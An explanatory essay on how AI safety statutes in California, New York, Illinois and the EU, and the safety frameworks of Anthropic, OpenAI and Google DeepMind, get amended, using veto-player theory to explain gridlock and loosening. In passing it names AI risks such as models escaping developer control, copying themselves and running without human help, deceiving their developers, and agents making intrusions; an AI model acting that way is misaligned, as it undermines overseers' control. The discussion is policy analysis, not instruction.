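# Revising AI safety rules: why statutes change more slowly than company frameworks, and how law can be built to adapt

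## Statutes, company frameworks and the problem of keeping pace

AI safety rules are meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They aim to prevent a model from giving expert help in making a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The rules are found in statutes and company safety frameworks. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and only a later law can change it. A company safety framework sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and the developer can revise it on its own.

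Company frameworks came before statutes. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, twenty leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments linked to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's legislature passed its own law the following year. Its opening findings, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), noted that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public. Three US states have since turned much of that practice into law, and the European Union has binding rules of its own. The same few companies are now subject to both statutes and frameworks, and the procedures for revising the two have almost nothing in common.

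### Four laws and a number

California moved first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

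New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating a "chapter amendment", a follow-up law that changes a newly signed one. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word. Some substantive differences remain. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California.

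Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq. It was the first of the three to require annual audits by independent third parties.

The EU AI Act is older and far broader, covering many kinds of AI systems. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* presents it as the EU's choice of binding rules at a time when most governments were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations. The part relevant here covers general-purpose AI models, with additional duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

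| Law | Signed or adopted | Takes effect | Compute threshold | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers; most duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; replaced 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California |
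| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California |
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | In force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 | More than 10^25 operations, for presumed systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties where there is systemic risk |

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is a total number of operations. Engineers also use FLOPS to mean operations per second, and CSIS mistakes the total for a speed. The state laws include in the total any computing the developer later uses to modify the model.

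The European threshold is ten times lower and works differently. A model above 10^25 is only presumed to have the high capabilities that trigger the systemic-risk duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models. Models below the threshold are still subject to the basic duties for general-purpose models. In its questions and answers on the Act, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission put the cost of a training run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros.

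Legislators worry about what a model can do, but they count the computation used to train it, mostly because a developer can know that figure in advance. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, whereas a company budgets its computing before training starts. The second half of California's act, in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, directs the state's advisers on future definitions to favor ones that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. EU lawmakers were more guarded. In a recital (an explanatory passage before the operative text) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they called training computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability as of the date the EU Act entered into force. That approximation can become less accurate over time, and people already dispute whether it has.

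The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December 2026 that states were still acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The federal government has relied on executive action and voluntary agreements. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the 10^26 figure for some obligations, but his successor rescinded the order. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government access to models before release. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, also counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence among the voluntary safeguards.

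The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter is called preemption. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the bill's prospects depend on the new Congress, which has not yet sat. Until Congress acts, most of the binding law in the United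 States comes from the three state laws.

### From hardest to easiest to change

Statutes are harder to change than company frameworks because legislators have to pass a new law. Amending one of the state laws takes a bill passed by both chambers of the legislature, normally with the governor's signature. In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have to agree on an amending law, as they did in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its amendments appear in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Legislatures also set the legal consequences of breaking a statute in advance. In California, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's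 summary, gives the same two figures for Illinois.

Agency regulations rank below statutes. A legislature can give an agency or executive the power to make binding rules, and the agency can then amend those rules without another vote, as long as it stays within that power. Breaking such a rule is normally treated like breaking the statute behind it. The four laws differ widely in how much power they delegate. California's Office of Emergency Services has only the narrow power to designate federal incident-reporting rules that companies can follow in place of the state's. It cannot change the 10^26 compute threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a different body reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which may ignore them. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services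 a general power to write implementing rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which DATUREX reproduces, the European Commission can amend that law's compute threshold to reflect the state of the art.

Guidance and codes of practice are softer still. A regulator explains how it reads the law, or endorses one way of complying with it, and can issue a new version when its view changes. The Commission adopted guidelines for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines came soon after a Code of Practice listing measures that companies can take to comply. Departing from the code does not in itself break the law, but a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither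 an approved code nor an official European standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Most companies would rather follow listed measures than defend their own, which gives the code more force than its formal status suggests.

Company safety frameworks are the easiest to change because the developer writes the framework, interprets it and decides when to replace it. Where no law refers to the framework, a company that breaks it faces only the consequences its customers, staff and critics can impose. The state laws change this only in part. In California, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the civil penalty, but it may still rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

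Legislators borrowed the idea of a framework from the companies, which now write their frameworks to fit the statutes. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with all three states' requirements.

The ranking reflects how many people must agree before the text changes. Amending a statute takes two chambers and usually a governor, while a few executives can be enough to revise a framework. But procedure is only a rough guide to speed. New York replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act 14 weeks after the governor first signed it, because she and the legislative leaders had already agreed on the new text. A company, meanwhile, can leave an obsolete framework in place indefinitely.

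### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to popularize the phrase, and in 2011 he edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant traced the gap to two causes. Lawmakers tend to write rules for current technology as if it would not change, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those rules have been getting slower.

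Both causes are visible in the AI laws. A fixed count of operations reflects conditions in 2023, when Biden's order adopted it. The process is also slow. California's first official recommendation on whether to change the count is due by 1 January 2027, fifteen months after the signing of SB 53, and any change would then need a bill. Illinois's audits begin almost eighteen months after the governor's signature. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, who gave "Three years is a lifetime in AI" as his reason for objecting to a proposed federal provision that would hold off state rules for that long.

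In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A rule that requires companies to disclose their practices needs less revision than one that prescribes those practices.

Some parts of a law become outdated faster than others. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by outcome, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Advances in AI do not make that definition obsolete, whereas cheaper or more efficient training can undo a compute threshold. Company frameworks can also fall behind. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only restricted access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House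 briefly explored government review of such models before release. CSIS describes the episode as a model crossing a capability threshold that the existing voluntary frameworks had not been designed to anticipate. Companies could, however, revise their frameworks without anyone else's approval.

Legislating sooner may not solve the problem of slow statutes, because of what is known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course easily, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the harmful effects are plain, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

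Lawmakers in the EU and California knew they were regulating AI early and expected to understand it better later. The EU acknowledged, in the same recital where it calls compute an approximation, that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. California's legislature wrote in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might eventually pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation might then be needed.

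Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would be wrong and to prefer choices whose errors show up quickly and are easy to correct. He was writing about choices between technologies, such as what kind of power station to build. Applied to rules about technologies, his advice favors those at the bottom of the scale, which are easy to revise.

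But a company that can tighten its framework in the week it discovers a new danger can loosen it just as quickly when a rival is ahead or a safeguard is holding up a release. Statutes are harder to change in either direction, though both remain possible. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That change required a bill and the governor's signature, and it was made in public, with opponents on the record. Lawmakers who want a binding rule to be easy to correct must find a way to avoid making it just as easy to abandon.

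## How a statute is amended, and why most attempts stall

An amendment to a statute is a bill, and it has to pass the same stages as the original law. Most AI bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 bills on every kind of AI in US state legislatures in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. Of these, 131 became law, or fewer than one in eight.

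### Through an American legislature

In a US state, a legislator introduces the bill and the chamber's leaders refer it to a committee. The chair usually decides whether it gets a hearing, so one person can kill a bill by not scheduling it. Bills that would cost the state money often go to a second committee that examines spending. A bill that survives committee needs time on the chamber's calendar, which the majority's leaders control, and then a majority vote. The second chamber repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first chamber has to vote again. The governor can then veto the bill, and in most states an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Sessions end on fixed dates, and a bill still pending when the last session of the legislative term closes has to start again.

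SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, passed both chambers in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Utah's HB 286 failed earlier in the process. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the Republican bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Senate's majority leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it, and the bill died in the Senate. The White House has no vote in Utah, but it could pressure the leaders who set the Senate's agenda. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session, Keith reports.

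Congress has the same stages and one further obstacle, the Senate filibuster, which means most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The FRONTIER Act has not come close to that vote. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no action after 23 July, when the bill went to two House committees. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Some Democrats have suggested a single select panel on AI for the new Congress, but Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions.

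### Through the European Union

The most important stopping point in the EU's process is the start, because only the European Commission can propose an amendment to the AI Act. Parliament and the Council can ask for one, but the Commission can decline. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal that has stalled. In February 2025, it announced it would drop a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it had proposed in 2022, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

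Once a proposal exists, a parliamentary committee drafts changes and the full Parliament votes on its position. The member governments work out their own position in the Council, where they need a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together holding at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35 percent of the population can block it. Negotiators from the Commission, Parliament and Council then meet in talks called trilogues to agree on one text. Parliament and the Council must both approve that text, and nobody can then veto it as a governor could. If they cannot agree, the proposal goes to further readings and finally a conciliation committee, where it can still fail.

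### Veto players and the gridlock interval

The political scientist George Tsebelis based a general theory on obstacles like these in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change, so an amendment can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing law. Tsebelis argued that policies become harder to change as the veto players' preferences move further apart, and often as the number of veto players grows.

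Suppose the strictness of an AI law runs from 0 to 10. A governor wants a 4, one chamber of the legislature wants a 6 and the other wants a 7, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its own number. If the law now stands at 5, the governor will veto a bill that raises it to 5.5, and both chambers will vote down a bill that lowers it to 4.5. Any law between 4 and 7, a range called the gridlock interval, is stuck in the same way, because any change would move it further from what at least one of the three wants.

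Now suppose training comes to require less compute, and some dangerous models fall below the law's compute threshold. The text has not changed, but its real effect falls from 5 to 4.2. Both chambers want to repair it. The governor blocks the repair because the law's effect, once a full point from what he wanted, is now only 0.2 away.

If the effect falls to 3, all three want a stricter law. But the governor's ideal is 4, only one point away, so he accepts nothing more than one point above 4, and the strictest law that can pass is a 5. In general, when a law's effect *q* has dropped below *L*, the lowest number any veto player wants, the strictest law that can pass is 2*L* − *q*. The governor's limit is the only one that matters as long as it is no higher than what the strictest player wants.

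| Real effect of the law | What all three would accept |
|---|---|
| 5 | No change |
| 4.2 | No change |
| 3.5 | Anything above 3.5 and up to 4.5 |
| 3 | Anything above 3 and up to 5 |
| 2 | Anything above 2 and up to 6 |
| 1 | Anything above 1 and up to 7 |

A small loss of effect therefore leads to no amendment, while a collapse can lead to a law stricter than the original. The new law's position within the range depends on who writes the proposal. If the starting point is 3, a governor who could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would propose 4, and the chambers would propose 5.

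The chamber that wants a 6 does not affect any of these results, because it accepts anything that the players at 4 and 7 both accept. Tsebelis called this absorption, and it is why counting veto players can mislead. Adding a fourth player who wanted a 5 would make the procedure longer without making the law harder to change.

A single decision-maker has no gridlock interval. If a chief executive wants a 6 and her company's framework slips to 4.2, she can restore it the same day. She can lower it to 3 just as quickly if a rival pulls ahead and her preference changes. Some government rules can also be changed by one person. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) contrast the EU AI Act, which they expected to be difficult to amend, with President Biden's executive order, which his successor was able to revoke alone.

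Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He lined legislators up along a policy scale and looked for the members whose votes decide whether a bill clears each hurdle. The senator who supplies the 60th vote decides whether a filibuster ends, and the member who completes a two-thirds majority decides whether a veto is overridden. Laws that fall between these pivotal members on the scale stay as they are, even when a majority in both chambers wants to change them.

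His model can be applied to the Congress that sits in January 2027, where Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A Democratic bill to tighten AI rules would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed it, an override would need eleven Republican senators and, if all 435 members voted, about 31 Republicans in the House. These counts assume that each party votes as a bloc, which is doubtful because Republican legislators in Utah and elsewhere have backed AI safety bills.

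Both theories also assume that preferences are fixed, but in practice elections replace veto players and incidents change their minds. If an incident convinced the governor in the example that the right number was 5.5, a law stuck at 4.2 could suddenly rise as far as 6.8. Legislators can also trade across issues. A player who dislikes stricter audits may accept them in return for a concession, which in the federal debate is usually preemption.

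### Thirty-nine months and eight months

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The member governments agreed on their position in December 2022, and Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December. Parliament and the Council gave final approval in the spring of 2024, and the law entered into force on 1 August, just over 39 months after the proposal. One reason for the delay was that AI changed while lawmakers were working on the text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the proposal was already 19 months old, and CSIS describes the EU as having "scrambled" to make the act cover generative models.

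The Digital Omnibus on AI amended that law in about eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main purpose was to postpone duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Those duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. It moved them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

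Part of the difference is size. The AI Act created a new field of law and new institutions, whereas the most important parts of the Omnibus changed dates. But small amendments stall too, and the approaching deadline probably mattered more. Usually, if an amendment fails, the law stays the same, which suits its defenders. Without this amendment, the rules would soon have become much stricter, before the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were ready.

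In the worked example, this is like a law that will jump to 9 on a known date. Even the player who wants a 7 would prefer anything between 5 and 9 to a 9, and the other two are even more eager to lower it. That ends the gridlock and gives everyone a reason to finish before the deadline. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which gave the negotiators something to offer those who disliked the delay.

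The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the AI Act quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the EU could tighten the act quickly in response to a new danger, because no deadline would give opponents of stricter rules a reason to act.

### Whether loosening passes more easily

In the simple model, a law at 5 is as hard to lower as it is to raise, but the record so far leans toward weaker rules. The EU postponed its high-risk duties. New York's replacement of the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. While Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced it with a lighter law based on giving people notice, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

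All three changes dealt with duties that had not yet begun to apply, which is probably when a duty is easiest to loosen. Companies can point to costs they are about to pay, while the law's supporters have no results to show and nobody has yet built a compliance department around the duty. A duty that has been in force for several years, with staff and auditors who depend on it, may be harder to remove.

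Changes in AI models also help people who want a weaker law when those changes make the existing one less effective. They then only have to block amendments, while anyone who wants the law stronger must get a bill through every stage where it could stall. This advantage exists whatever either side spends on lobbying, though spending can widen it.

Attempts to loosen rules can still fail. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, which under Senate rules needed only a simple majority. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast. It failed because hardly any senators were willing to vote for it, not because of the filibuster. Three successful revisions and one defeat are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that legislators are more willing to delay or trim duties than to give up the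 power to impose them.

### Several legislatures at once

A stalled bill in one state does not stop other states from acting. Suppose five legislatures each have an independent one-in-five chance of passing a needed update in a given year. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The real figure would be lower, because the same companies lobby in every state and, as in Utah, the White House can intervene in any of them. Even so, a revision is likely to come sooner from several slow legislatures than from one.

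Because states legislate separately, a proposal dropped in one can still pass in another, as happened with third-party audits. According to CSIS, early versions of New York's bill required audits, but the requirement was removed before signing after fierce opposition. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois passed one as a firm obligation in 2026. A Michigan bill also contains one, but it is not close to approval.

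One state can be enough to tighten the rules that leading developers follow nationwide, because a company that writes a single framework for all its American business has to satisfy the strictest state that covers it. Loosening them requires the strictest state to act, and then the next strictest if its rules are still too demanding. This works against the drift toward weaker rules that gridlock produces within a single legislature.

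Companies object that they have to comply with many rules at once, and that the rules may conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a panel in December 2026 that some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it, Keith reports. He argued that such inconsistencies are hardest on small businesses. That concern carries more weight for AI regulation in general than for the frontier laws, because those put their main duties on the largest developers and the three enacted so far are close copies of one another. They could still diverge as each new state adds definitions and deadlines, and a single legislature can impose a poor rule on the whole country as well as a good one.

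### What the federal bills would do to state law

Federal preemption would replace this parallel system with a single legislature, Congress, where many players can block a change. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so a general override needs an act of Congress or a series of court victories.

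The most serious legislative attempt began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set federal rules for frontier developers and stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports, citing Trahan's office, that this pause would have blocked a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data.

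Opposition came from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". On 16 June, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress asking it to drop the freeze, which they warned would restrict them while AI was advancing quickly. The signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, by the count in Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The sponsors spent the seven weeks after the draft's release reworking it and narrowing the preemption, then introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

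The July bill has no three-year limit on its preemption clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. Because the clause covers "new substantive obligations", it is unclear whether those three would stay in force. Even if they did, no state could add to them on transparency, audits or incident reporting.

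States would keep laws protecting children, rules for businesses that use AI, generally applicable law and control over their own purchasing. Under the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), state attorneys general who opt in could also sue over violations of the verification rules, for up to $1 million a day per violation, but their legislatures could no longer raise the standards they enforce.

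The bill would rely on a new Commerce Department official instead of fifty state legislatures. The official could set minimum requirements for company frameworks by regulation, which would allow some tightening without Congress. The official could also raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, bringing them under the bill's main duties would probably take another act of Congress.

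In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, the areas the FRONTIER Act covers, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read another provision as preventing states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. If he is right, state courts would lose a power they have today.

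The draft also left out most of the FRONTIER Act's means of revision. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, described its rulemaking powers as "almost nonexistent" in comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock allowed that this might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch to use such powers responsibly. But a law that stops states from regulating the subject and gives an agency little power to update it leaves almost every correction to Congress. The journalist Shakeel Hashim warned in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that passing the bill could forestall stronger regulation later. The gridlock interval gives his warning some support, because once a federal law exists that several veto players find tolerable, those who want a stricter one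 have to win over each of them.

Anthropic's June policy framework had said that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacted a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Critics said the company's draft bill failed that test. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the draft already protected whistleblower laws and state liability law. He promised new wording to clarify that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that does not limit regulation in some way. Their support for a federal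 safety law therefore depends on including preemption.

Trahan has since moved toward a narrower form of preemption. Her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November 2026, uses "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would displace only weaker state rules. States could then keep tightening their rules while Congress was stuck. Industry would get a national minimum but not the single rulebook it has asked for, so the bill may lose votes it needs in the Senate. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A law with a 72-hour reporting deadline and no audits is stricter on reporting but weaker on auditing than a law with a 15-day deadline and audits, and companies would have good reason to take the question to court.

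## How companies revise their own safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks go through none of these legislative stages. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the three developers with the longest records of revising theirs.

### Who has to agree

Anthropic's rules for revising its framework are the most explicit. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose each change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of the directors. The trust can object but has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text by the date it takes effect and record the changes in a log. It does not have to give advance notice or invite outside comments.

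At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year. At Google DeepMind, internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, oversee the Frontier Safety Framework, but the company has published less about who must approve changes.

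In Tsebelis's terms, these companies have few veto players, and those few usually want similar things. A chief executive who proposes a change normally sits on the board that approves it. The board could still refuse, so Anthropic's policy is a little harder to loosen than it would be if one executive could rewrite it alone.

Outsiders get involved later, when Anthropic applies its framework. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose. It must get an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, and it approves the reviewers. About once a year, another third party checks whether Anthropic followed the framework's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

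METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, and its redactions limited the estimates METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

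A reviewer with that much access can reveal when a company has interpreted a threshold leniently. But METR has no say in how Anthropic words the threshold or whether Anthropic keeps it in the policy.

### Version histories

The table classifies each revision by how it changed the company's earlier promises. The Anthropic entries follow the company's own change log, and the Google DeepMind entries cover the first three versions of its framework.

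| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards; longer gap between evaluations; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed, mostly loosened |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
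| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | End of the pledge to pause; new Risk Reports and public safety goals | Loosened on pausing, tightened on reporting |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Automated-research threshold reworded; company notes that it may pause even when not obliged to | Clarified, with some change of substance |
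| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and approves reviewers | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons reworded | Clarified |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated-research threshold narrowed; fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted Risk Report; company must disclose redactions | Mixed |
| OpenAI Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version | – |
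| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | Clearer safeguard requirements; persuasion dropped as a tracked risk; clause on competitors | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security levels; approach to models that deceive their developers | Mostly tightened |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews for some internal uses | Tightened |

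Anthropic's nine versions span 1,023 days, an average of 128 days between versions. The average gap was 222 days up to version 3.0 and has been 34 days for the four revisions since. Google DeepMind's first three versions came about 247 days apart. OpenAI left its first version in place for 484 days, and in August 2026 it announced another rewrite after intrusions by its agents that summer.

Complete rewrites are much rarer than small revisions. Anthropic's came 392 and then 497 days apart, close to the single gap between OpenAI's and longer than the eight months the EU needed for its Digital Omnibus. These gaps reflect how often a company chose to issue a new text, not how long the work took, and no opponent was delaying it. Companies can also correct a definition every month, something legislatures can rarely do.

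Anthropic can change some of its plans without issuing a new version of its framework. Since February 2026 it has kept its concrete targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious merely because it missed it. One goal set that February was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that matched the combined efforts of outside hackers paid to look for them. Anthropic, which set the test, ran it and judged the result itself, reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

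### First guesses

The best argument for easy revision is that many early rules were guesses. Anthropic's 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. By October 2024 the company had decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards, and changed the policy so that the ability would prompt more testing instead.

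The first version of Anthropic's framework required a full round of evaluations every three months. Running them took staff time that could have gone to improving the tests, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months. Another early rule set a sixfold buffer between the models being tested and the level of danger, measured in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic dropped the number because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. If these rules had been in a statute, they would have stayed in force until a legislature amended it.

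The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define. Anthropic wants it to mark the point where AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, which it takes to mean two years' normal progress in one. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of that growth in one year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

But suppose that progress would by now have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and that with it growth continues at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, but the observed pace has not changed. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold, because a steady trend may continue. The February text had left this question open, and the decision is defensible, but it also made the threshold harder to reach when the company was getting close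 to it.

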